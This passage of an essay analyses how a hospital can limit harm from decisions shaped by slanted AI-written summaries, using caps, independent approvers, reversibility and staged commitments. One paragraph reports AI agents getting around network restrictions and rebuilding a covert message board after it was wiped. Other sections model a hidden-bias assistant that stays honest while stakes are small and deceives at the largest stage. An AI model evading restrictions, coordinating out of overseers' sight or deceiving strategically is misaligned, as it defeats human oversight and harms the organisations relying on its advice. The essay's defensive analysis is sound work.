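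Where the records give no answer, the hospital should treat the decision as large. UK law similarly treats a contract as above the threshold for the full procurement rules if a public body can't estimate its value. The official *Guidance* expects this to be rare and recommends a best estimate from the available information. That is reasonable for ordinary uncertainty, but the available information may be the misleading summary. If 5% of the hospital's 1,000 small purchases had no reliable size, the stricter rule would add 50 referrals a year, or about one a week. If 40% had none, senior staff would probably start approving referrals without much thought, and the hospital would need better records before the rule could work.

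### What a second approver adds

Many organisations require two people to approve large payments. This works well against a lone dishonest employee, who then needs an accomplice, but less well against a flawed AI summary, which can mislead two honest approvers if both read it.

Ghanem uses a formula for checks on software that shows why. The formula concerns a program's builder and its tester, but the same arithmetic applies to two approvers. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their chances of missing the manipulation in a particular document, the average chance that both miss it is:

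E[*m*₁] × E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

The first term is the product of their average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the documents that fool one approver also tend to fool the other. Suppose each approver misses 20% of manipulated summaries. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those summaries get past both. But suppose one manipulated summary in five is so convincing that each approver misses it 90% of the time, and each misses the others 2.5% of the time. Each approver still misses 20% on average, but about 16% now get past both, so adding the second approver reduces failures by only a fifth.

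Research on medicines suggests that second checks are often not independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the process as "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and a buyer reordering gloves might reason the same way.

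Some evidence favours double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to it, although only 260 prescriptions in the study had a double check. The same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks prevent more errors than one. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent.

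*Automation bias and errors* (2000), an older study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is closer to the problem of AI advice. It found that two-person crews using automated aids were just as likely as people using them alone to follow a wrong instruction from the aid or to miss a problem it failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Someone relying on a summary that leaves out a product recall could make the second kind.

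None of these studies tested procurement committees, whose members have more time and can ask for more documents. The results still suggest giving the second approver different material. That person could start from the original bid and write down a view before seeing the summary or the first approver's decision. The review of nurses' checks similarly recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order. Ghanem also cites experiments in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgement first.

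A second summary from another company's AI system would probably help less. In a preprint that Ghanem discusses, researchers combined five AI-generated versions of a program by majority vote. The vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been independent, because different models often failed on the same tests.

### Applying the cap to the £10 million contract

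The hospital's £500,000 cap blocks the five-year contract as the supplier first offered it. Suppose the supplier then proposes a three-month term for £500,000, with options to extend it one quarter at a time, up to five years in total. If the hospital ignores the options, the contract fits under the cap and one approval is enough. If the hospital includes them in the contract's value, as UK law does, the contract is still worth £10 million and the cap blocks it.

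How much the first signature commits depends on who can extend the contract. If the hospital has to approve each extension, the first signature commits only £500,000, and blocking the contract would achieve little. If the supplier can extend the contract on its own, the first signature commits the full £10 million. Automatic renewal is almost as bad, because a hospital that forgets to give notice commits another £500,000 each quarter. An exit fee also adds to the commitment. If leaving early costs £1.5 million, the hospital would pay £2 million even if it left after three months.

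The hospital should therefore count toward the cap everything it could have to pay without a new approval. It should still use the full £10 million to decide how many suppliers to invite and how carefully to review the bids, because the deal could eventually cost that much.

The fresh approvals need the same cap. In Salisbury, the director of procurement can normally approve contracts of up to £499,000. But Wyatt and Webb also let the director approve extensions up to the value of the original contract, if the original recommendation listed them. On a plain reading, if the board had approved a £10 million contract with an optional five-year extension, the director alone could later commit another £10 million. The board would have seen the option at the start, but five years later prices and the quality of the gloves may have changed, and the director could decide after reading only an AI-written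 summary.

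## Reversibility, or the difference between revoking a decision and undoing its effects

Revocation means withdrawing a decision so that it has no further effect, while restoration means undoing the effects it has already had. If the hospital group cancels its glove contract after three months, the deliveries stop. To restore its earlier position, the group would also have to recover its money, cure any patients who caught infections through torn gloves, and persuade its old supplier to return at the old price. It may be unable to do all of this.

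A contract can allow a decision to be revoked, usually with a notice period and sometimes an exit fee, but it can't guarantee that the effects can be undone, because that depends on what has happened since.

A document can still influence people after it is withdrawn, just as the biased autocomplete suggestions still influenced people who were warned about them afterwards. If the hospital withdraws a misleading summary, the committee members who read it may still favour the supplier. The hospital would do better to have people who never saw the summary make the new decision.

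### A matter of cost and time

Managers often sort decisions into reversible and irreversible ones. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compared them to two-way and one-way doors in a shareholder letter that Farnam Street quotes. He wanted people to make irreversible decisions slowly and carefully, and to make reversible ones, which he thought were far more common, quickly. This saves time, but decisions labelled reversible can differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse. A hospital can leave both a one-month software trial and a five-year contract with a £2 million exit fee, but leaving the contract is much harder.

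*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) instead treats reversibility as a matter of degree, based on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and whether a substitute can replace what was lost. Another brand of glove is a good substitute if surgeons only need gloves that fit and don't tear, but nothing adequately replaces a finger that a patient loses to an infection.

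The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests checking whether a decision's effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them. The extra cost of overpriced gloves ends with the last order, so revoking the decision is enough. But if the hospital has closed its sterilising unit because the supplier promised to do the work, cancelling the contract won't reopen the unit, because someone has to pay for new machines and hire staff.

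### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A software accident shows that revoking a decision can fall far short of undoing its effects. CrowdStrike sells a security program that many companies and hospitals run on their Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small file to help the program gather data on new kinds of attack, and the file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file could reach only computers that had a recent version of the program and were online during those 78 minutes, but that still came to 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

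Withdrawing the file protected every computer that came online later, but many of those that had already crashed stayed broken. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledged that some kept crashing and couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. A hospital could likewise be cut off from a remedy if its glove supplier also ran the ordering system it needed to buy from anyone else.

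People therefore had to repair the machines by hand at first. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running the program were online. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, within the normal weekly variation. On this measure, restoration took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as revocation. The percentages include machines that never received the file, so they probably overstate how quickly the crashed machines recovered.

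Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet services of 2,232 American hospitals from outside and detected disruption at 759. About 58% of the services recovered within six hours, while about 8% were out for more than 48. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as access to medical records or scans. The researchers could see which services had failed but not whether any patient was harmed. Some hospitals cancelled elective operations, and restoring the computers didn't undo the delay for those patients.

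CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file told the program to read a 21st piece of input when the program supplied only 20. The company had checked the file, but its validation software expected 21 pieces and approved it. The company also trusted the file because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. It has since begun releasing such files to a few machines before the rest.

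No AI system misled anyone here, and in one respect the accident was easier to deal with than a manipulated purchase, because nobody could overlook millions of crashed computers. A hospital, by contrast, might buy slightly worse gloves for a year before anyone noticed a pattern.

### Adding up the loss

A simple formula brings these costs together:

loss = harm per day × (detection lag + time to reverse) + cost of reversing + harm that cannot be undone

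The detection lag is the time between a decision taking effect and someone noticing that its results are bad. Suppose the new gloves cost the hospital £5,000 a day in waste, delayed operations and extra treatment. Staff take 45 days to notice and another 15 to end the contract, so the gloves cost £300,000 over those 60 days. The hospital also pays a £200,000 exit fee and suffers £100,000 of harm that nobody can undo, for a total loss of £600,000.

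If nobody notices for the full five years, the daily harm alone exceeds £9 million. The contract might contain the most generous exit clause ever written, but it makes no difference if the hospital has no reason to use it. (This is a severe case, since the contract itself costs only about £5,500 a day. At £500 a day, five years of harm would come to a little over £900,000.)

The exit fee in the example equals 40 days of harm, so a manager who spends six weeks trying to negotiate it away will lose more than the fee, even if she succeeds. When the hospital draws up the contract, it should put at least as much effort into noticing problems early as into lowering the fee.

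People can also notice a problem without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents got around network restrictions during training and testing. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Similarly, a hospital's theatre staff may report torn gloves for months before anyone connects the reports with the new contract.

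The OpenAI incident also shows that a reversal may not last. The company wiped a message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Similarly, the hospital could cancel its contract, then sign a similar one a few weeks later because the same slanted assistant recommended it. Reversing a decision therefore has to include finding out what misled people, or at least keeping the suspect material out of the next decision.

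The formula assumes every day does equal harm, which is rarely true. Reversing a decision often gets more expensive with time, as the old supplier finds other customers and staff forget the old procedures. The formula also can't put a fair price on an injury. It is still useful for finding where the hospital is exposed. The exit fee is in the contract, but the detection lag isn't written down anywhere, and the source may be able to lengthen it through the monthly performance reports it writes.

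### What a right to leave is worth

Two papers explain why it can make sense to give something up to keep the ability to change course. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the development of wild land whose value is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, a planner who compares average costs with average benefits will take the irreversible step too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because the calculation leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

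Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a decision made over two periods. In the first, a planner either preserves an ecosystem or alters it permanently. The planner then learns the ecosystem's true value, but can choose again only if it was preserved. The extra value of preserving it comes from being able to base the second choice on that knowledge.

A break clause, which lets a buyer leave a contract early, offers a similar advantage without the wait. Suppose the hospital's contract has a 60% chance of gaining £10 million, compared with the present supplier, and a 40% chance of losing £10 million. If the hospital signs without a break clause, the contract is worth on average:

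0.6 × £10 million − 0.4 × £10 million = £2 million

Now suppose a break clause costs £1 million, and the hospital always learns the truth in time to avoid the whole loss. The average value rises to:

0.6 × £10 million − 0.4 × £0 − £1 million = £5 million

The clause is a bargain on these assumptions, but they are generous. The hospital may never find out that the contract is bad, and if it does, it will already have lost something. If *q* is the chance that it recognises a bad contract, and *s* is the share of the loss it then avoids, the average value with the clause, in millions of pounds, is 1 + 4*qs*. The clause is worth buying only if *qs* is more than a quarter. A hospital that recognises half of its bad contracts and avoids half the loss on each averages £2 million, the same as without the clause.

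### When the source controls what the hospital learns

Suppose the supplier's AI system writes the performance reports, and they are always favourable. The hospital never uses its break clause, so *q* is zero and the contract is worth £1 million on average. Without the clause, the contract would have been worth £1 million more.

This fits the economic theory. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that the option value in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's sense can't exceed the value of the information the decision-maker will receive. If the information is worthless, so is this benefit of keeping the choice open. (The result needs some modification where the hospital can buy any amount, and isn't choosing between the whole contract and nothing.)

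False information can be worse than none. In Traeger's model, the chance to learn never makes the planner worse off, but the model assumes that the planner learns the truth. Suppose someone could make every good contract look bad, as well as making every bad one look good. A hospital that believed the reports would leave all its good contracts, keep all its bad ones and still pay for the clause, for an average loss of £5 million. A hospital that knew the reports were worthless would ignore them and sign without the clause, for an average gain of £2 million.

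People seem to value flexibility more when they expect to learn something. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested Henry's prediction in the laboratory and found strong support for it. People who expected more information before a later choice chose positions that were easier to reverse. This is sensible, but a supplier could exploit it by offering the hospital a break clause together with a free monthly dashboard on the quality of the gloves. The committee would feel safer signing, although the supplier would decide what the dashboard showed.

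Reversibility therefore protects the hospital only where it has an independent outcome measure, one that the source can't write, select or alter. For gloves, the hospital could use the tears that theatre nurses count, the infections that its own laboratory confirms and the deliveries that its warehouse scans. It should choose these measures before signing, because otherwise the supplier could truthfully report that 99% of deliveries arrive on time and leave out the tears. If the AI assistant that recommended the contract also summarised the nurses' records, the hospital would again be relying on the source for evidence about its own advice.

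Some decisions have no good outcome measure. If an AI-written report leads the hospital to merge two departments, nobody will know how they would have performed separately. The hospital should then give little weight to a promise that it can reverse the decision later, and rely more on a tight cap.

### Rights to reverse that nobody uses

Even with good information, people may keep a decision they should reverse, partly because of status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) compared the health plans that Harvard employees chose. Existing staff could switch to newly available plans, but were less likely to choose them than new employees of a similar age.

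Money already spent can also keep a bad project going. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent 90% of its budget on a new plane when a rival launched a better one. About 85% said they would spend the rest. Among people told of no earlier spending, only 17% said they would put money into the plane. The choice was hypothetical, but a hospital that has spent £2 million on a contract and trained 400 nurses to use the products could easily reason the same way.

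Some people will also have personal reasons to continue. The manager who recommended the contract would have to admit a mistake, and the supplier's staff may by now be helping to run the stockroom. Shu and Wei use a mathematical model to argue that as an organisation gives a system more of its work, other processes adapt to the system and make it still more attractive to use. They offer no data, but the difficulty of replacing an old payroll program makes the claim plausible.

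A sunset clause is meant to overcome this inertia by ending a law or contract on a fixed date unless someone renews it. But the date doesn't guarantee that the measure will end. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. By contrast, a 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. Renewal alone doesn't show that a sunset clause failed, since legislators may have had good reasons to keep the surveillance powers.

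The hospital could let its contract expire every year unless the committee renewed it. If the committee judged each renewal from a misleading summary and approved 90% of them, a bad contract would last 4.1 years on average instead of five. The daily harm would fall from about £9.1 million to £7.5 million, a small reduction for the work of renewing the contract every year. The clause would reduce the harm much more if renewal depended on the nurses' count of torn gloves.

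The hospital can also decide in advance when it will leave the contract. For example, it could commit to leaving if more than two gloves in 100 tear in any three months, unless people who took no part in the original decision vote to stay. The contract can then end without the person who chose the supplier having to admit a mistake. However, an automatic exit can do harm if the measure is wrong or if surgeons run out of gloves. The hospital therefore needs a replacement supply, and someone should check how the nurses counted the torn gloves.

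Finally, the hospital should practice switching suppliers before it needs to. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the authority to stop something "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. After its accident, CrowdStrike planned to test whether it could roll back updates. The hospital could buy one ward's gloves from a second supplier for a month each year. This would cost little, and the hospital would learn whether the second supplier can deliver, whether the ordering system accepts it, and whether the nurses can use its products.

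### When refusing or waiting is the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on only one of the two choices being irreversible. A planner who preserves a forest can still cut it down next year, but one who cuts it down can't get it back. In many hospital decisions, saying no can be irreversible too. If the hospital turns down a place in the queue for a scarce vaccine, another buyer may take it, and reconsidering later won't help the patients who fall ill that winter.

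Delay can also reduce the benefit. If the hospital waits a year before signing its five-year contract and the end date stays the same, only four-fifths of the gain or loss remains. If it learns the truth during that year, it will sign only a good contract, so waiting is worth 0.6 × £8 million, or £4.8 million. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only £1.6 million, less than the £2 million from signing at once. The £3.2 million difference is the value of learning if the hospital waits, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* also concludes that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. A hospital that waits for more reports from the same source may lose part of the benefit without resolving the uncertainty.

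*Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) finds that irreversibility is usually a reason to commit less at first, but can be a reason to commit more if expanding later has a fixed cost. For example, a hospital may do better to build both rooms of a sterilising unit now if adding the second later would mean closing the whole unit for three months.

A source that wants to prevent a change can exploit cautious rules. Suppose a hospital's present supplier charges £3,000 a day more than a new bidder, on a contract that continues until someone replaces it. The hospital requires three approvals for any change that is hard to reverse, and none for leaving things as they are. The present supplier only has to raise plausible doubts about the new products. If these delay the decision for 90 days, the hospital pays an extra £270,000 that no one approved. Refusing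 can also make someone look good. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

The hospital can reduce this problem by treating a refusal or a long delay as a decision. Someone should record what it costs per day, when the committee will review it, and what the hospital could no longer do by then. The formula for losses applies here too, with the present supplier's extra £3,000 as the harm per day. But the estimate shouldn't come from the bidder, since a claim like "this price holds only until Friday" is occasionally true but is also an old sales tactic.

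Signing and refusing an offer don't always call for equal caution. Several companies sell surgical gloves, so a hospital can usually refuse one offer and find another of similar value. Stricter rules for signing than for refusing therefore make sense for gloves, but much less so for a scarce vaccine or a proposal to fix a ventilation system that is already making patients ill.

### Effects that nobody can recall

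Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, and banks can sometimes recall a payment, but disclosing data can't be reliably undone. If the hospital gives a supplier access to 200,000 patient records and later withdraws it, the supplier can't copy any more records, but the hospital can't be sure of removing the copies that already exist. The supplier may sign a certificate of deletion, which is useful if the hospital has to sue but doesn't prove that every employee and subcontractor has complied. Nearly all the harm falls under the last heading of the loss formula, and even a short detection lag may be too long.

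Verbruggen's question about substitutes helps separate different kinds of information. The hospital can replace a leaked password in minutes, but it can't give a patient a new medical history. Other information loses its value over time, such as the prices in a competitor's bid, which may be of little use after two years. The hospital could therefore accept some risk with passwords and old prices that it shouldn't accept with diagnoses.

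Information that stays sensitive has to be protected before it is disclosed. The hospital can run the supplier's stock-control program on its own computers and block it from sending data out. It can remove names and diagnoses that the program doesn't need, or supply invented records until it has checked how the program behaves. Each of these steps takes time and may make the software less useful, but they keep the records inside the hospital even if a misleading memo has persuaded it that the supplier is trustworthy.

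## Staged commitments

In a staged commitment, an organisation commits in parts and has to approve each part separately. The hospital group could divide its £10 million contract into 20 quarterly stages of £500,000 and owe nothing for the next quarter until someone has checked the results of the last one.

Payment by instalments looks the same in the accounts but offers no such protection. A hospital that signs for five years and pays £500,000 a quarter has made one decision, and it owes the whole £10 million from the first day. A pilot is also different, because its purpose is to learn. The hospital may try the gloves on one ward for six weeks and throw the leftovers away. Each stage of a staged commitment is part of the real purchase, so it should be worth having even if nothing follows it. Gloves are easy to buy this way, but a patient-record system isn't, because a hospital that stops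 halfway may have two systems that can't exchange data.

### How the stages work

The size of a stage determines how much the hospital commits before it can next stop. Its length matters too, because problems take time to appear. If torn gloves take six months to show up in the infection figures and each stage lasts three months, the hospital will have committed £1 million before it sees any evidence. Shorter stages would only add approvals made without new evidence.

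Between stages, someone applies a test. Suppose the contract is bad and each test has a chance *q* of revealing this, independently of the others. The average number of stages the hospital pays for is then:

[1 − (1 − *q*)^20] / *q*

If *q* is 50%, the hospital pays for two stages on average, or £1 million. If *q* is 10%, it pays for almost nine, or £4.4 million. If the test never reveals anything, the hospital pays for all 20. Real tests are rarely independent, since a measure that misses a fault in March will probably miss it again in June, so the true figures are likely to be higher.

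Frequent tests can also end good contracts by mistake. If each of the 19 tests between stages wrongly fails a good supplier 5% of the time, that supplier has only a 38% chance of reaching the last stage. A failed test should therefore delay the next stage while someone investigates, and the contract should end only if the problem is real.

The infection-control team could apply the test by comparing the nurses' counts of torn gloves with a pass mark set in advance. The supplier, the AI assistant that recommended it and the manager who chose it should not apply the test.

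Purchases should stop unless someone approves the next stage. To keep the contract going, a source then needs 20 positive decisions, whereas if the contract continued by default, it would only have to keep people busy or unconcerned. Any automatic exit also needs a replacement supply, because without one the committee will approve every stage to avoid running out of gloves.

### Starting small with a doubtful partner

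In the economic model of *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who doubt each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. A good partner can benefit from cooperating indefinitely, while a bad one will eventually betray. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) uses the same model to show that two good partners can sustain cooperation, however pessimistic they are about each other at first, as long as they start with low stakes and raise them over time.

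Some invented figures show why this helps. Suppose only one supplier in ten is honest. A contract with an honest supplier is worth £2 million to the hospital, and a contract with a dishonest one costs it £10 million. If the hospital signs at once, it loses £8.8 million on average. If it spends £100,000 first, and every dishonest supplier cheats at that point, it loses an average of £90,000 to dishonest suppliers and gains an average of £200,000 from honest ones, for a net gain of £110,000.

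But a dishonest supplier has little reason to cheat on a £100,000 order if it knows that a £10 million one will follow. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, analyse this trade-off. In their model, a manager chooses the size of a project in each period and an agent then cooperates or betrays, which ends the relationship. All gains and losses scale with the size of the project. Suppose an agent would gain *x* times as much from betraying as from one period's cooperation, and values the next period at a fraction *d* of the present one. The agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying next period when the project grows by a factor of:

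(1 − 1/*x*) / *d*

If the project grows faster, the agent prefers to wait. In one of the paper's numerical examples, *d* is about 0.905 and *x* ranges from 11.5 to 30 among the bad agents. By this formula, the project can grow by nearly 7% a period before the agents with the most to gain from betrayal prefer to wait, and by about 1% before those with the least to gain do.

The manager also has to resist raising the stakes ahead of schedule. Suppose the plan leads every bad agent to betray in the first period. After one period of cooperation, the manager is sure the agent is good and wants to raise the stakes to the maximum immediately. A bad agent who foresees this will behave well for one period to reach the higher stakes. The hospital could have the same problem if a director, impressed by an excellent first quarter, persuaded the committee to skip to the full contract. The hospital should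 fix the timetable in advance and make it harder to speed up than to slow down.

Laboratory experiments offer some support for starting small. Hua and Watson cite one by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-period game started low to achieve cooperation. In another, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, people who knew very little about each other's motives built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

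The theory is less reassuring for the hospital than these results suggest. In Hua and Watson's model, the manager sees a betrayal as soon as it happens, but a hospital may take months to notice bad gloves. The model also has no final period, whereas a supplier on a five-year contract that doesn't expect another one has no future business to protect in the last stage.

A cheat may also come back under another name. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which people can leave a partner at any time and find a new one who knows nothing of their past. Low stakes at the start of every relationship then penalize cheating, because the cheat has to repeat the unprofitable early period. The hospital should therefore put every new company through the small first stage, including one that claims to continue the business of a trusted supplier. It should do the same when an AI software supplier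 replaces the model behind an assistant.

### When a deceiver waits

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. Only actions can show reliability, so an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives a hostile adviser a reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, and then use the credibility earned to deceive when a decision is important enough.

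The condition for waiting is simple to derive. Let *s*(*t*) be what the source would gain by deceiving the hospital at stage *t*, after which the hospital never trusts it again. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value to the source today of £1 at the next stage. An impatient source has a low *d*, and so does one that doubts whether the next stage will happen. If the source deceives now, it gains *s*(*t*). If it waits for one stage, it gains *s*(*t* + 1), which is worth *d* × *s*(*t* + 1) today. It therefore waits whenever:

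*d* × *s*(*t* + 1) > *s*(*t*)

Suppose the hospital has no cap and buys in stages of £100,000, £1 million and £10 million, and that a deceiver gains the full value of the stage. Each stage is ten times the size of the one before, so the source waits unless *d* is below 0.1. Few suppliers are that impatient. With a *d* of 0.5, deception is worth £100,000 at the first stage, £500,000 at the second and £2.5 million at the third, all in today's value. The source behaves perfectly until the hospital has committed £10 million. (The condition leaves out the profit from honest business, which gives the source another reason to wait.)

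With equal stages, a source has no larger prize to wait for. When each is worth £500,000, a source that cheats takes at most £500,000 before the next test, provided the test works. If the hospital wants its stages to grow, the condition limits how fast they can. With a *d* of 0.9, each stage can be about 11% larger than the one before. At that rate, quarterly orders would take four years, most of the contract's term, to grow from £100,000 to £500,000.

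Keeping the timetable secret would help only a little. In one of Sobel's models, as Hua and Watson describe it, chance determines how much is at stake in each period. The adviser can't plan for a particular date, but it can still tell the truth on small matters and wait for a large one. The hospital could also lower *d* by replacing suppliers often and unpredictably, so that a dishonest one would cheat early, on a small order. But a supplier that behaves well to keep the business would then have less reason to do so.

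Police forces and financial regulators warn about investment scams that exploit this kind of trust. A victim deposits a few hundred pounds on a fake trading website, sees a profit and manages to withdraw some of it. The withdrawal feels like proof that the site is genuine, so the victim deposits their savings and never gets them back. The withdrawal was a real test, but the site passed it because the criminals were willing to pay out a few hundred pounds for the chance to steal much more.

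If a hospital's managers let staff approve larger purchases based on an AI assistant's summaries because the first 300 were accurate, they are raising the stakes because of its record. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) finds that in a repeated game of advice, rising stakes are the only arrangement possible in equilibrium when the possible conflict of interest is large. In that game, though, the person who receives the advice privately knows how far the two sides' interests differ, whereas a hospital whose assistant has a hidden slant knows less about that difference than the source of the advice does.

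Staging still catches most bad suppliers, namely those that are impatient, careless or incompetent. It can also catch an assistant with a crude built-in bias, which will favour the same products at every stage because it has no plan to wait. It may not catch a patient deceiver, who will aim for the largest stage or the last one. The hospital should therefore keep the last stage within its £500,000 cap, however well the earlier ones went. It could also hold back part of the final payment until the nurses have used the last delivery.

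### What venture capitalists do

Venture capitalists usually fund young companies in stages, giving each one enough money to reach its next goal and then deciding whether to continue. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors concentrated on young and high-technology companies, where founders know much more than outsiders. They also monitored companies more often in industries that had fewer tangible assets or spent more on research.

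An investor would most want to be able to stop under these conditions. The pattern suggests that the hospital should use shorter stages when there is less to inspect. Someone can inspect a warehouse full of gloves, so the stages of a glove order can be fairly long. A consultancy that promises to "transform patient flow" offers little to inspect, so it should need approval more often. The pattern doesn't show that staging improved the investors' results, since they may have chosen to watch the riskiest companies most closely.

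Each new test also gives people another reason to cheat. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) uses a theoretical model to show that an investor's right to abandon a project encourages its founder to make short-term results look better, so that the investor is less likely to stop. A glove supplier might send its best batches in the last month of each quarter, or deliver early to improve its punctuality score while letting quality slip.

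Cornelli and Yosha's remedy for inflated results is convertible debt, which lets the investor either demand repayment of a loan or exchange it for shares in the company. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, an earlier version of their paper, explains that inflated results make the investor less likely to close the project but more likely to take the shares. If the investor takes the shares, the founder keeps less of the profit, so the founder has less reason to exaggerate.

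The hospital could copy this by making the supplier pay a rebate of 10% of the savings it reports. A supplier that invented £400,000 of savings would owe £40,000. That might deter the supplier if exaggerating did little for its prospects. But it would gladly pay £40,000 to keep a contract that earned it £50,000 in profit each quarter, so the hospital would still need its own figures.

Staging may not increase faking overall. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015), another theoretical paper, finds that two short rounds of funding can lead to more or less faking in total than long-term funding. It also finds that measures against fraud have more effect when regulators aim them at the first round. A hospital that saves its auditors for the last stage, where it could lose the most money to a supplier that waits to cheat, may therefore miss the best time to stop suppliers from faking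 results. It makes sense to audit the figures early and also limit the last payment, since an audit of honest early results won't reveal a supplier's plan to cheat later.

### Small steps that make larger ones easier

Each stage gives people a chance to stop, but psychologists have found reasons to expect that they will keep going. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed, but among those who had earlier accepted a small sign with a similar message, 76% did. This became known as the foot-in-the-door effect. Later reviews of similar experiments found a much smaller effect on average, and some experiments found none, so the original figures are a poor guide to what a procurement committee would do.

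The decision to continue after bad news is closer to the hospital's problem. In 1976, Barry Staw asked business students to split a company's research money between its divisions in two rounds. When the division they had chosen did badly, they gave it more in the second round than students who had taken over someone else's choice did. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. It resembles the sunk-cost effect, but it depends on the person's responsibility for the original choice as well as the money already spent.

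Together these effects could make staging worse than a single decision. Suppose a committee has a 30% chance of approving a bad £10 million contract when it must approve all the money at once. If it decides in 20 quarterly stages of £500,000 instead, it may relax and have an 80% chance of approving the first stage and a 95% chance of approving each later one. Its chance of spending the whole £10 million is still about 30%. But it will also spend part of the money in many of the cases where it would previously have refused, so its average spending on the bad contract rises from £3 million to £5.1 million.

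The figures are invented, and a good test between stages would change them a lot, but they do show that the committee shouldn't treat the first stage as a £500,000 decision. It should examine the supplier as if it were signing for all five years, then commit to only one quarter.

People who took no part in the original choice could vote on the later stages, as with an early exit, but they would know less about the contract and may depend more on the AI-written summary. As a compromise, the original committee could explain the contract and answer questions, while people from another hospital in the group compare the nurses' counts with the pass mark and vote. The voters could also ask whether they would choose this supplier if they were starting today.

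### Cloudflare's change after November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, now applies staged commitment to its settings, a change it made after an outage on 18 November 2025. A new database permission had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to identify automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit and made the software fail on machines across the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers saw errors from 11:28 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

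Engineers had been introducing the permission to one part of the database at a time. But the database produced a new file every five minutes, and each file went to the whole network at once. Whether a file was good depended on which part of the database had produced it, so for a while the network kept recovering and failing again, which made staff suspect an attack. A hospital could make a similar mistake by approving a glove contract one quarter at a time while changing the order forms on every ward in the first week.

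An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but staff were not concentrating on restoring an older version of the file until 13:37. When a test only raises an alarm, the damage continues while people work out the cause, which is a good reason to let a failed test stop the next stage automatically.

Cloudflare had another accident before it finished the repairs. On 5 December it was urgently protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), it was introducing the main change gradually when staff noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They switched the tool off, a side change that looked harmless, through a different system that sends changes to every server within seconds. This exposed an old programming error, and about 28% of the web traffic that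 Cloudflare serves failed for around 25 minutes.

A third accident gives better evidence for staging. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated clean-up task that began to delete all the internet addresses that certain customers had asked Cloudflare to manage, instead of only those due for removal. The task worked through the list step by step, and it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. If it had deleted them all at once, stopping it would not have saved the rest. But the steps included no automatic test, and Cloudflare took more than four hours after the task was stopped to restore the last addresses.

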